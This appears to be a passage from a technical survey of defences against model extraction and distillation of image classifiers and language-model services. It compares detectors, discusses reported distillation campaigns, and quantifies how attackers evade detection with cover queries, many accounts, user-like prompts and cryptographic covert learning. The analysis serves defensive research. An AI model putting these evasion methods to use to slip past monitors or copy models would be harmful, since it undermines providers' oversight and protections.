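Hiding attack queries from PRADA is harder, because the cover queries must make the distances between an account's queries follow a bell curve. *PRADA* estimates that this takes three to ten cover queries per attack query, even for an attacker who knows the detector's secret threshold. For example, Papernot and colleagues' attack on the traffic-sign classifier would need 41,160 cover queries to hide 6,680 attack queries.

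These are lower bounds because the researchers picked suitable distances without producing images that had them. When they tried to produce such images from noise, or by adding noise to real pictures, the cover queries and the attack queries formed two separate peaks instead of one bell curve. They also tested candidate images one by one, but after finding about 50 that worked, they had to test thousands to find the next. Unaltered photographs often pass PRADA without cover queries, so an attacker who sends them can avoid this work.

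In 2021, Pal and colleagues tested whether attackers could evade their detector, VarDetect, by mixing ordinary queries with attack queries. VarDetect compares an account's latest 100 queries with normal data. The attacker had a limited set of real in-distribution images and sent them between the attack queries. An account shared by several people, only one of whom is copying the model, would produce the same pattern. When attack queries made up 15% of the traffic, VarDetect detected every attack except one, in which the attacker sent unrelated photographs to a traffic-sign classifier. It detected that attack at 25%. For a classifier of clothing images, it missed the attacks when attack queries made up 5% of the traffic.

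Pal and colleagues estimate that an attacker must send 4 to 6.67 queries in total for each attack query, which assumes that attack queries make up 25% or 15% of the mix. In most of their tests the attacker would need more, since VarDetect still caught the attack at 15%. At 5%, each attack query requires 20 queries in total. However, the detector's threshold was strict. In a separate test at the same threshold, VarDetect also flagged honest customers on two of three tasks, because their pictures showed classes missing from the training data.

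### Comparing a window of text with past traffic

Text queries are harder to judge one at a time, because attackers can easily write or collect sensible questions. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* therefore tests whole windows of traffic, which may contain both hostile and ordinary queries:

1. A public language model converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
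2. The service collects 1,500 incoming queries, from one account or from several.
3. It compares this window with 20 random batches of past ordinary queries and averages the 20 results.
4. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

The comparison in step 3 uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of how far apart two collections are. If the past queries have embeddings $x_i$ and the incoming ones $y_j$, and "avg" stands for the average over all pairs, the service computes

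$$\text{MMD}^2 = \underset{i\neq j}{\text{avg}}\;k(x_i,x_j) + \underset{i\neq j}{\text{avg}}\;k(y_i,y_j) - 2\,\underset{i,\,j}{\text{avg}}\;k(x_i,y_j).$$

The function $k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$ measures the similarity of two embeddings. It equals 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, and $\sigma$ determines how quickly it falls. The detector averages four versions of $k$ with different values of $\sigma$. The first term is the average similarity among past queries, the second is the average similarity among incoming ones, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups.

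Suppose two ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.4, two attack queries 0.7, and one of each 0.3. A window of ordinary queries scores about 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. A window of attack queries scores 0.4 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.5.

When ordinary queries dilute an attack so that only a share $\rho$ of the window is hostile, the expected score is $\rho^2$ times the score for a purely hostile window. In the example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.005 at a share of 10%, and to 0.00125 at 5%. Halving the hostile share doubles the number of queries the attacker must send, but cuts the expected score to a quarter.

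The service needs no examples of attacks to set the threshold. The researchers compared 1,000 pairs of ordinary batches and chose the value that 95% of the results stayed below. The false alarm rate on ordinary windows was 0.3%, lower than the 5% that would be expected from this threshold, because step 3 averages 20 comparisons. An average varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold, so it rarely exceeds the threshold by chance. With only one comparison per window, the false alarm rate was 5.3%.

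### Results for diluted attacks

The researchers tested 14 combinations of attack queries and ordinary queries. The attacks included those of Krishna and colleagues, Birch and colleagues, and Li and colleagues. For comparison, the researchers adapted older detectors to the same embeddings and set all the thresholds from ordinary traffic. The table shows the share of windows each detector flagged, averaged over all 14 combinations and three runs.

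| Detector | Ordinary windows | 5% hostile | 10% hostile | 25% hostile | 50% hostile | 100% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis distance caught more of the windows with 5% attack traffic than MMD did, but it also flagged one ordinary window in seven. MMD might have caught as many with a lower threshold. In a smaller test on five combinations, lowering the threshold raised MMD's detection rate at 5% attack traffic from 74.4% to 83.6% and its false alarm rate from zero to 1.6%.

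The adapted version of SEAT flagged windows with unusually few near-identical queries as well as unusually many. This change more than doubled its average detection rate, so some attackers' questions were evidently more varied than ordinary users'. In forms closer to the originals, neither older detector could usefully distinguish attackers from ordinary users on text. PRADA flagged 51.6% of ordinary users' streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams, while SEAT flagged 14.3% of ordinary users' streams and 15.0% of attackers'.

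MMD needs large windows to find diluted attacks, because chance variation in the score shrinks as the window grows while the signal stays the same. In the smaller test, windows of 100 queries exposed only 1.2% of attacks when attack queries made up 5% of the total, and 4.8% when they made up 10%.

The average of 59.0% also hides large differences between query sources. Krishna and colleagues' attacks show this best, because they use both random words and Wikipedia text:

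| Task | Random words, 5% hostile | Wikipedia text, 5% hostile | Random words, 10% hostile | Wikipedia text, 10% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST2) | 88.0% | 52.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence comparison (MNLI) | 65.3% | 11.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) | 86.0% | 4.0% | 100% | 60.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 90.7% | 4.0% | 100% | 51.3% |

Wikipedia text also produced better surrogates than nonsense text did, so an attacker who switches to real text gets a better copy and is harder to detect.

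The false alarm rate would probably be higher than 0.3% in real use, because the ordinary test queries came from the same collections as the past traffic. Customers' interests change over time, and queries from a new group of customers could look like an attack. The test also depends on reference traffic that contains no attack queries, since these can distort the threshold.

### Many windows in a row

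An attacker who wants answers to 10,000 attack queries and keeps them at 5% of the traffic must send 200,000 queries in total, which fill about 133 windows of 1,500. At $1 per 1,000 queries, the bill rises from $10 to $200.

The attacker also has to find 190,000 different ordinary-looking queries, because repeating a few would create the near-identical pairs that SEAT counts. But an attacker with that many realistic queries could train the surrogate on the answers to them and would hardly need the 10,000 attack queries. Cover queries are therefore most useful when the surrogate can learn something from the attack queries that it can't learn from ordinary ones, such as exactly where a class border lies.

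If the service catches each window with a probability of 59%, it will raise about 79 alarms over the attack's 133 windows. The attacker has only a 1.2% chance of passing the first five windows unnoticed, and would have just 375 useful answers by then. Even if the service catches only 4% of windows, as with Wikipedia text on SQuAD, the attacker's chance of passing all 133 is about 0.4%.

An honest customer who sends 200,000 queries goes through as many tests as the attacker. At a false alarm rate of 0.3%, such a customer has about a one-in-three chance of triggering at least one alarm. The service should therefore wait for several alarms before it acts, which makes little difference against an attacker who triggers 79.

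All these probabilities assume that the windows are independent, so that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the next. The study's results contradict this. For Li and colleagues' medical questions, MMD caught an average of 46.7% of windows at a share of 5%, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points between runs. Each run tested 50 windows. If the windows were independent and every run had the same chance of catching them, the standard deviation would be only about seven points. The random choice of past traffic and threshold evidently makes a detector good or bad at catching a particular attack in all the windows it tests.

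An attacker facing a badly calibrated detector might then pass every window. If one calibration in ten left the detector unable to catch anything, the attacker would escape one time in ten, no matter how many windows the service tested. A service could reduce this risk by regularly drawing new reference batches and resetting the threshold, but that would not help if the attack queries were too similar to the ordinary ones.

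The calculation also holds only if the service tests this attacker's traffic separately. In a window that combines many accounts, other customers' queries hide the attacker's, so the attacker doesn't have to send ordinary ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 hostile queries among a million, the hostile share is 0.1% and the signal is a millionth of its full strength.

### Attack queries chosen to look normal

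Instead of paying for extra ordinary queries as cover, an attacker can choose queries that resemble normal traffic. The MMD study measured how much this weakens an attack on one task, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. It compared MeaeQ, an attack that selects its queries from Wikipedia text, with two variants, one that penalises queries for raising the MMD score and one that prefers queries close to ordinary traffic.

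| Choice of queries | Windows caught, 5% hostile | Windows caught, 10% or more hostile | Surrogate's accuracy | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 84% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Penalty for a high MMD score | 70% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Closest to ordinary traffic | 78% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

Guessing between two classes gives about 50% accuracy, so the first variant lost about a third of the surrogate's accuracy above that level. It lowered detection by 14 percentage points at a share of 5% and not at all at higher shares. The attacker loses more than they gain, because at a detection rate of 70% they would still have only a 0.2% chance of passing five independent windows.

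Even the small drop in detection is uncertain. If this test used 50 windows like the main one, the difference between 84% and 70% is seven windows. In the main experiment, MMD caught an average of 94.7% of windows for the same attack and task, so results vary by about this much between runs. The loss of accuracy looks more reliable because both variants show it, but the researchers tried only two. They caution that an attacker who has a larger pool of text or rewords the queries might do better.

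Pal and colleagues tried a similar attack with images of handwritten digits. Their attacker knew exactly how VarDetect encodes images and repeatedly changed the pixels to move each query's encoding towards the centre of the normal data. VarDetect caught the altered queries at every step size, even after 5,000 rounds. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because pulling every query towards one point does not reproduce the spread of normal traffic. Yao and colleagues' attacker, who matched each photograph to a particular training image, was much more successful against FDINet on CIFAR-10.

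### Natural questions without cover

The query-detection test in the 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, used only attack queries, with no ordinary ones mixed in. The benchmark covers six attacks on language models, but the researchers report query detection for only two sets of queries. However, four of the six attacks take their questions from the same fixed pool and differ only in how they train the surrogate afterwards, which doesn't change the queries a detector receives. The detectors failed to recognise questions from that pool, so they should fail against all four attacks.

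The fifth attack is Li and colleagues' method, which MMD and SEAT caught. The sixth, Model Leeching, has no result in the benchmark. But in the MMD study, the detector caught every window containing Model Leeching queries, even when they made up only 5% of the window, probably because they all contain the same template.

The pool is hard to detect because 80% of it consists of prompts that real users typed into a chatbot. An attacker who sends such prompts doesn't need to mix in ordinary queries, at least against detectors that judge batches of 50. Larger batches might reveal a small difference from customers' prompts, but Liu and colleagues did not test any.

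Using the natural questions did not consistently reduce quality. With 1,000 queries to a Llama model, the simplest attack on the pool produced a surrogate that averaged 61.1% accuracy on six public tests, compared with 59.1% for Li and colleagues' method. With a Qwen model as the target, the simplest attack did worse, at 57.6% compared with 63.3%. Much of this accuracy probably came from the public models the surrogates were built on, since the Llama surrogate trained on the pool scored 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000.

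## Many accounts, and what tests of inputs can detect in principle

Cover queries use up the query budget, but an attacker can also spread queries over more accounts. Most stream detectors check each account separately. An attacker who sends 1,640 queries a week from one account fills the 100-query window of VarDetect, the detector by Pal and colleagues, about 16 times a week. With 50 accounts, each account sends about 33 queries a week and takes about three weeks to fill its window.

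Detectors that compare an account's queries with one another lose most of their comparisons when the attacker uses many accounts. The 1,640 queries make about 1.34 million pairs if they come from one account. If they are split over 50 accounts, only about 26,000 of those pairs (2%) have both queries in the same account, and an account-level detector never examines the rest. Testing the whole service's traffic as one stream covers every pair, but the attack's queries are then a smaller share of the traffic being tested.

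A service can first try to link the accounts through payment details, network addresses or devices. If the attacker hides those links, the accounts still all send queries about the subject the surrogate is meant to learn. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested whether a service can find such a group from the queries alone.

### A million chat turns and 17 later weeks

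Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. It identifies users only by hashed IP addresses (codes that replace their network addresses), and Khilar treated each code as an account. This is an approximation, because students at a university may share one address and one person may use several. The conversations also come from a consumer chatbot, whose users may behave differently from companies that send queries through an API.

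The detectors were developed on about a million messages from 98,331 addresses, sent between April 2023 and April 2024. Repeatedly adjusting a detector to the same weeks makes it look better than it is. Khilar therefore froze the design and ran the detectors once on messages from 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, with thresholds set from the preceding 31 weeks.

In each test, 50 of the real users active that week were replaced by 50 simulated attacker accounts, which each sent about as many messages as a typical user. In the main campaign, the accounts sent questions from MetaMathQA, a public collection of generated maths problems. The service should raise an alarm in weeks with a campaign, but in no more than 1% of weeks without one.

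### Comparing directions instead of sizes

The most successful detector, which Khilar calls hollowed selection, works as follows:

1. A language model converts each query into an embedding, and the service combines an account's embeddings into a fingerprint of its topics.
2. The service subtracts the fingerprint that ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks would produce, then removes the week's average shift. What remains is the account's deviation, $y_a$.
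3. For every two accounts, it measures whether their deviations point the same way:

$$R_{ab} = \frac{y_a\cdot y_b}{\lVert y_a\rVert\,\lVert y_b\rVert} \quad (a\neq b), \qquad R_{aa}=0.$$

4. It finds the group of accounts whose deviations agree most, using the matrix's main eigenvector.
5. It scores how strongly the group concentrates on a broad topic compared with how many near-duplicates it sends. An alarm follows if the score exceeds the 99th percentile of scores from past weeks.

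An earlier version, the two-scale test, also used the size of each deviation in step 4. Suppose two attacker accounts have deviations of (6, 1) and (6, −1), where the first number measures maths and the second chemistry. Their product is 35. A student who asks only about chemistry has a deviation of (0, 12), whose product with itself is 144, so the student outweighs the attackers in the comparison.

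If the attackers replace half their questions with ordinary ones, their deviations shrink to about (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and the product falls to 8.75, but $R$ stays at 0.95. Setting $R_{aa}$ to zero also keeps the student from standing out just for liking chemistry. In practice, the ordinary questions add some randomness to the directions of the deviations, so this padding still helps the attackers a little.

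### Results on the later weeks

The table shows how often each detector caught a campaign in the frozen test. The multi-outlier detector works like hollowed selection but examines up to 20 candidate groups. The "least detectable" campaign consists entirely of real users' messages, half of them about maths.

| Traffic | Two-scale | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
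| Maths problems | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Half maths problems, half ordinary messages | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Least detectable | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Random real messages | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Simple maths campaigns were thus detectable in 86% to 100% of weeks, at about twice the intended false alarm rate. Hollowed selection caught padded campaigns 50% to 57% of the time when Khilar varied the choice of messages, 89% with a different embedding model, and 96% when the test included every account with at least five queries that week. No other detector caught padded campaigns reliably at a similar false alarm rate.

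Khilar tried account-level tests only on the development weeks, where they caught at most 1% of the campaigns. In the same weeks, MMD, the test of whole windows discussed in the previous section, caught 60% of the maths campaigns, but its false alarm rate was 11.6%, far above the 0.3% its designers measured on their own data.

Detection also depends on the campaign's subject. On the development weeks, the two-scale test caught 93% of maths campaigns, 62% of programming campaigns and only 1% of campaigns that used Alpaca, a collection of instructions on many subjects. An attacker who wants to copy a model's general abilities would presumably send broad queries like these, so the high detection rates apply to attackers with a narrow aim.

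All these rates rest on few independent observations. Traffic within a week is similar, so Khilar counts weeks rather than individual tests. Even 24 weeks without a false alarm would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 12%.

### How much the undetected campaigns taught

Khilar also trained a small public language model, SmolLM2-360M, on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected. It initially solved 3.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school-level maths. After 3,000 queries, it had improved as follows:

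| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 10.4 | 100% |
| Half maths problems, half ordinary messages | 7.6 | 73% |
| Maths problems rewritten to resemble users' messages | 4.4 | 42% |
| Least detectable | 2.2 | 21% |

Both campaigns in the last two rows escaped every detector in the comparison, but no campaign that escaped them all passed on more than 42% of the full gain. A lack of suitable questions limited these campaigns. The small language model that rewrote the maths problems imitated users badly, and a classifier accepted only 7.9% of its rewrites as user-like. After Khilar selected the rewrites to match real messages as closely as possible, the campaign was only as varied as a set of about 151 different questions.

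The 42% is therefore not a firm ceiling. A stronger model would probably write more convincing questions, as Khilar acknowledges. The test had 400 problems, so a gain of 4.4 points means about 18 more correct answers. The answers used for training came from datasets and old chat logs instead of a live target model.

How much an attacker loses by hiding also depends on what the surrogate can already do. Another small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from 100 maths problems and no more from 900. It gained about as much when half the queries were ordinary messages, so hiding lost the attacker little or nothing. Khilar attributes this to the model already having the skill and needing to learn only the answer format.

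### Honest groups and large populations

The detectors respond to an unusual shared topic, whatever the reason for it. Khilar designed the two-scale test to exploit a supposed difference between generated and ordinary questions, but in one comparison it caught 94% of campaigns with maths questions written by people and 79% of campaigns with generated ones.

Honest customers who test a model's maths skills are therefore hard to distinguish from attackers. When ten accounts worked through the GSM8K questions as a benchmark, hollowed selection raised an alarm every time in the frozen test. With three accounts, hollowed selection raised an alarm 34% of the time and the two-scale test raised one 88% of the time. Khilar recommends treating an alarm as a reason for a person to review the accounts, not as proof of copying.

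Ordinary users also form such groups, such as when a homework deadline brings many students to the same problem. A test can detect an attacker's group only if that group stands out from the most distinctive honest group of the same week. Khilar estimated how closely accounts moved together by comparing real weeks with the same weeks after shuffling queries between accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones, so a service can't assume that a threshold from last year still works.

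The main obstacle is that attackers may be a very small share of a large service's accounts. They made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in the weekly tests, but 50 attackers among 100,000 customers would make up only 0.05%. Khilar built larger populations by pooling accounts from different weeks, and found no detector that was both sensitive and properly calibrated when attackers made up 2.5% or less. The two-scale test's detection rate fell from 100% when attackers made up 20% of accounts to zero when they made up 0.5%.

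The signal was still present at 0.5%. When Khilar gave the scoring step the true list of attackers, their score exceeded the threshold every time, so the detector had failed to find the right group. Checking many candidate groups largely solved this problem for unpadded campaigns, but only with thresholds set on the test data, which a real service can't do. With thresholds from past data, the best false alarm rate in these larger populations was 5%.

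This also limits the result about capability. If a large service can't detect even the plain maths campaign, the attacker doesn't need to pad it and can keep the full gain.

Query monitoring works much better when a service has already linked some of the accounts by other means. Khilar started with 30% of the attackers' accounts and found 96% to 100% of them by adding the 50 accounts whose deviations agreed most with those of the known accounts. This test assumed that the service knew how many accounts to look for. Attackers can also weaken such a monitor by influencing the data it uses to learn what traffic is normal.

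### When honest groups send the same queries

Better detectors might improve on these results, but some limits apply to any test of queries. Suppose that a group of honest users appears in a share $\pi$ of ordinary weeks, and that its queries follow exactly the same joint distribution as the attackers' queries. A test that catches the attackers with probability $P$ must also flag this honest group with probability $P$. These false alarms alone affect a share $\pi P$ of ordinary weeks. If the total false alarm rate may not exceed $\alpha$, then

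$$P \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

For example, if a maths class produces such a group in one week out of five and the service accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, no test can catch the attackers more than 5% of the time. If the honest group appears in at most one week out of 100, the formula sets no limit. The limit depends on how often honest customers behave like the attackers.

Atli and colleagues made the same kind of argument about single inputs, and Khilar extends it to all the queries from any number of accounts. The argument applies best when an attacker runs a chatbot and forwards its customers' real questions, which companies reported attackers doing in 2026. Khilar did not test this case, and even here the distribution of the attacker's queries might differ from that of ordinary users' queries, for example because one forwarding account mixes several people's conversations.

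### Small differences and long observation

If the attackers' traffic differs at all from ordinary traffic, a service can accumulate evidence over time. The relevant measure is the relative entropy $D$, the average amount by which one week of attack traffic favours "attack" over "no attack" on a logarithmic scale. Under Khilar's assumptions, the best possible test needs on average about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

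weeks to detect the campaign. Suppose a weekly alarm goes off in 1% of ordinary weeks and 50% of attack weeks. Then $D = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} = 1.61$, and detection at $\alpha = 1\%$ takes about three weeks. If the alarm goes off in only 10% of attack weeks, $D$ falls to 0.14 and detection takes about 32 weeks.

An attacker who imitates customers closely but imperfectly therefore delays detection. The delay may be enough, since a copying campaign can end long before week 32. The formula also assumes that weeks are independent, but a detector whose calibration makes it miss a particular attack may miss it every week, as the MMD results suggested.

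### The square-root law

The same reasoning limits how many useful queries an attacker can hide. Suppose a share $p$ of ordinary queries happens to be useful for training the surrogate. An attacker who sends $n$ queries drawn at random from ordinary traffic gets about $pn$ useful ones and looks perfectly normal. The attacker can then raise the share of useful queries slightly. By the time an ideal monitor would be expected to notice, the number of extra useful queries is only about

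$$m = \sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}.$$

Khilar's example has 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, or 19,680 in total. In WildChat, 1.48% of messages fell in the useful maths region, so about 291 of the attacker's queries would be useful by chance. With $\alpha = 1\%$,

$$m = \sqrt{2 \times 0.0148 \times 0.9852 \times 19{,}680 \times 4.605} \approx 51.$$

The total rises from 291 to 342. The standard deviation of the number of useful queries is about 17 here, so the 51 extra queries are three standard deviations. The square root appears because this chance variation grows with the square root of $n$, so an attacker who sends four times as many queries can hide only twice as many extra ones.

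A cautious attacker would have to stay well below the 51 queries. A service that simply counted useful queries over the twelve weeks could set its limit at about 331 with a false alarm rate of 1%, and that limit would expose an attacker who sent 342.

However, this calculation assumes that the service knows which accounts to watch and which queries are useful. In Khilar's "least detectable" campaign, half the queries were about maths, compared with 1.48% of ordinary queries. By the same theory, an ideal monitor would need an average of only about three of the campaign's queries to detect it. The campaign escaped the actual detectors because they had to find the accounts first.

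If the service doesn't know which accounts to watch, attackers can pose as honest users who mostly ask about maths. In WildChat, such users made up 0.25% of accounts. Among 100,000 accounts, about 250 would be honest maths users, and Khilar calculates that about 14 attacker accounts could hide among them for twelve weeks. At 33 queries a week each, those 14 accounts would send about 5,500 queries over the twelve weeks, more than half of them useful. That is far more than 51, although Khilar calls the number of accounts small.

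### Testing how accounts react

These limits apply to a service that only observes. Khilar also simulated a service that slows down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether related accounts take over the group's work. Because the schedule is random, an attacker can't distort the comparison by changing what normal traffic looks like. The test caught every simulated campaign that moved its work to accounts the service had not flagged.

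It also flagged between 82% and 98% of honest teams that share their work in the same way. Twelve weekly rounds take almost three months, during which honest customers in the suspicious group get slower service.

### Covert learning

In Khilar's law-matching limit, the attacker gets past the test because honest users send the same queries. An attacker could also use cryptography to give queries a hidden structure that no efficient test can find. Canetti and Karchmer (2021) developed this idea in *Covert Learning* for scientists who want to learn from experiments that competitors can watch, and noted that it also applies to model extraction.

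A covert learning algorithm must learn a good model of the target function while making its record of queries and answers look as if it came from random examples. More precisely, a program that has only random examples must be able to produce a fake record that no efficient program can distinguish from the real one. A monitor can therefore learn nothing from the real record that it couldn't learn from random examples.

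The method relies on a problem called learning parity with noise (LPN). A parity function adds the bits at secret positions in its input and returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Anyone with enough correct answers can find the positions by solving linear equations. But if a small share of the answers is randomly wrong, no one knows an efficient way to find the positions, and cryptographers generally assume none exists.

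Canetti and Karchmer use this noise to disguise each query $q$ that the learner really wants to ask:

$$\hat q = Xs \oplus e \oplus q.$$

The columns of $X$ are random queries that the learner also sends, $s$ is a secret choice of some of them, $e$ flips a few bits at random, and $\oplus$ adds bits so that $1 \oplus 1 = 0$.

Suppose the target is the parity of the first and third bits of a four-bit input. To find out whether the first bit matters, a learner needs the target's answer to 1000. The learner sends the random queries 0110 and 1101, adds them to get 1011, and then adds 1000 to get the disguised query 0011, which it also sends. The target returns 1 for all three queries. Adding the answers gives $1 \oplus 1 \oplus 1 = 1$, which is the answer to 1000, a query the learner never sent.

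Without noise, an observer could add the three queries and recover 1000. Flipping a few bits prevents this when the inputs are long and the learner sends many queries, provided LPN is hard. The noise also makes some decoded answers wrong, so the learner repeats each question with new disguises and takes the majority answer.

This example covers only parity functions. Canetti and Karchmer also give an algorithm for decision trees of moderate size, under the stronger assumption that LPN is hard even for algorithms with much longer (subexponential) running times.

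Returning false answers might not stop such an attacker either. In an extended version, the learner mixes examples whose correct answers it knows with its other queries. Whoever falsifies the answers can't tell which queries are checks, so the learner is likely to notice the false answers and can stop before training on them.

### A limit on defences that only observe

Karchmer (2023) used covert learning to derive a general result about detectors in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*. An observational defence tries to recognise copying from the distribution of a client's queries. MMD, PRADA and SEAT are examples. According to the benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, they can use only the submitted queries, not the returned answers, the attacker's training procedure or the finished surrogate.

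Karchmer calls such a defence complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers before they can copy the model. The main theorem concerns models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent. If the subexponential LPN assumption holds, no efficient observational defence for such models can be sound while meeting even a basic form of completeness. The attack works without knowledge of the particular defence and doesn't adapt its queries to earlier answers.

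The framework also lets a service prove that copying is hard, provided its defence is complete and sound and the model is hard to learn from random examples. But the theorem shows that for decision trees, no efficient defence can be both complete and sound.

### How far the theory is from real services

Canetti and Karchmer's algorithm for decision trees assumes that normal inputs are uniformly random bit strings. Queries disguised to match such inputs would look like noise if sent as images, and an image classifier's filter for out-of-distribution inputs might refuse them. The theorem therefore does not show that an attacker can covertly copy a traffic-sign classifier.

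Karchmer extended the method to some other distributions in which the parts of an input are independent. This excludes photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. The extension also works only for functions that depend on very few of their inputs, roughly the logarithm of the total number, which would be on the order of a dozen of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture.

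Covert learning is also useful only when the attacker can't learn the target from random samples of normal inputs, which look normal by definition. Ordinary photographs and questions have been enough to make good copies of many image and text models, so attackers who can collect them have little need for covert learning's cryptography.

The number of queries may be another obstacle. For parity functions, the proof guarantees only that each decoded answer is correct more than 50.1% of the time. If the actual rate were that low, the learner would need more than a million repetitions to be 99% sure of a single bit. The rate may be higher, but an algorithm that is efficient in theory can still be far too expensive at an API's prices.

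In *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025), Anand, Caro and colleagues observe that few new covert learning algorithms have appeared since 2021. They suggest that the definition may be too demanding and the need for hardness assumptions too restrictive. Their algorithms avoid those assumptions, but they learn from quantum data rather than copy models through an API.

*Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) relaxes the definition for a learner that divides its queries among $k$ servers. Any $k-1$ of the servers together can learn no more than random examples would reveal. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for functions that are sums of a few weighted parities. If we think of the servers as accounts, a service that examines each account separately would find nothing, but the guarantee no longer holds if the service combines the queries from all $k$.

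## Commercial language-model services, where almost any text is accepted

A traffic-sign classification service can refuse unrelated images, such as pictures of cats, without annoying many customers. But customers of a general chatbot send tax questions, poems, computer code, blood-test results and text they pasted by mistake, in dozens of languages, so nearly anything an attacker might write is in-distribution.

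A chatbot service could still refuse strings of random words like those Krishna and colleagues used. This would do little to stop an attacker, who can send real questions just as easily and get a better surrogate from them. Input filters are more useful for text services with a narrow task. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives the example of a model tuned for financial data analysis, which a competitor might want to copy. Such a service could refuse questions about poetry, but the competitor would presumably ask about balance sheets, and the service has to accept those questions.

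Providers of general chatbots therefore focus on who sends the queries, how an account behaves over time, and how much each answer reveals. The attackers these providers describe differ from most of those in the research. Many are AI developers who want to improve their own models' coding or reasoning and don't need to match the target closely on everything else.

### What the companies reported

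The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using answers from its model, Claude, to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought | How Anthropic identified the developer |
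|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial versions of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

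Anthropic says the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. Its one example, an approximation of the real prompts, asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which an honest customer might also ask. Anthropic noticed the pattern because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

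An attacker who varied the wording and subjects more would remove much of that evidence, but not the evidence in the last column, which doesn't come from the text of the prompts. Khilar's simulations also suggest that monitoring queries works much better once a service has linked some of the accounts by other means.

Although the queries were spread over many accounts, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, enough for most of the account-level detectors described earlier. Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, which implies an average of more than 3,400 exchanges each. The harder problem for these detectors is that the individual prompts looked ordinary.

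In one case, a single network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which served as cover queries. In the laboratory, cover queries use up the attacker's query budget, but these didn't because other people wanted the answers. Diluting the traffic also weakens the traffic-window test.

Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini models. The prompts instructed Gemini to reason in the user's language, and their breadth suggested an attempt to copy its reasoning in languages other than English across many kinds of task. The campaign was broader than Anthropic's example, so a detector looking for an unusual shared topic might have missed it. The group says Google's systems recognised the attack in real time and "lowered the risk", but does not say by how much. It attributes the extraction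 attempts it has seen to companies and researchers around the world.

OpenAI made its accusations in a letter to the US House Select Committee on China, also in February 2026. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI said that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. OpenAI added that the employees had written code to collect outputs from US models for distillation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that OpenAI described this as part of an effort to "free-ride" on the work of US developers.

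### The US government's advisory

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on large-scale distillation of American models by Chinese AI developers. They accused six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three that Anthropic had named. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in millions of requests since at least late 2024.

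The agencies' warning signs mostly concern behaviour. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, coordinated activity across accounts and sudden changes in identifying data. The agencies also recommend stronger identity checks and closer monitoring of single subscriptions that send as much traffic as a large company.

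None of these signs proves copying. A hospital that summarises records overnight uses a model around the clock, and a start-up that launches a popular app may reach its limit on the first day. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that heuristics can easily confuse large business customers and benchmark tests with distillation. The signs are more convincing in combination, especially if supposedly unrelated accounts share payment details and become active at the same moment.

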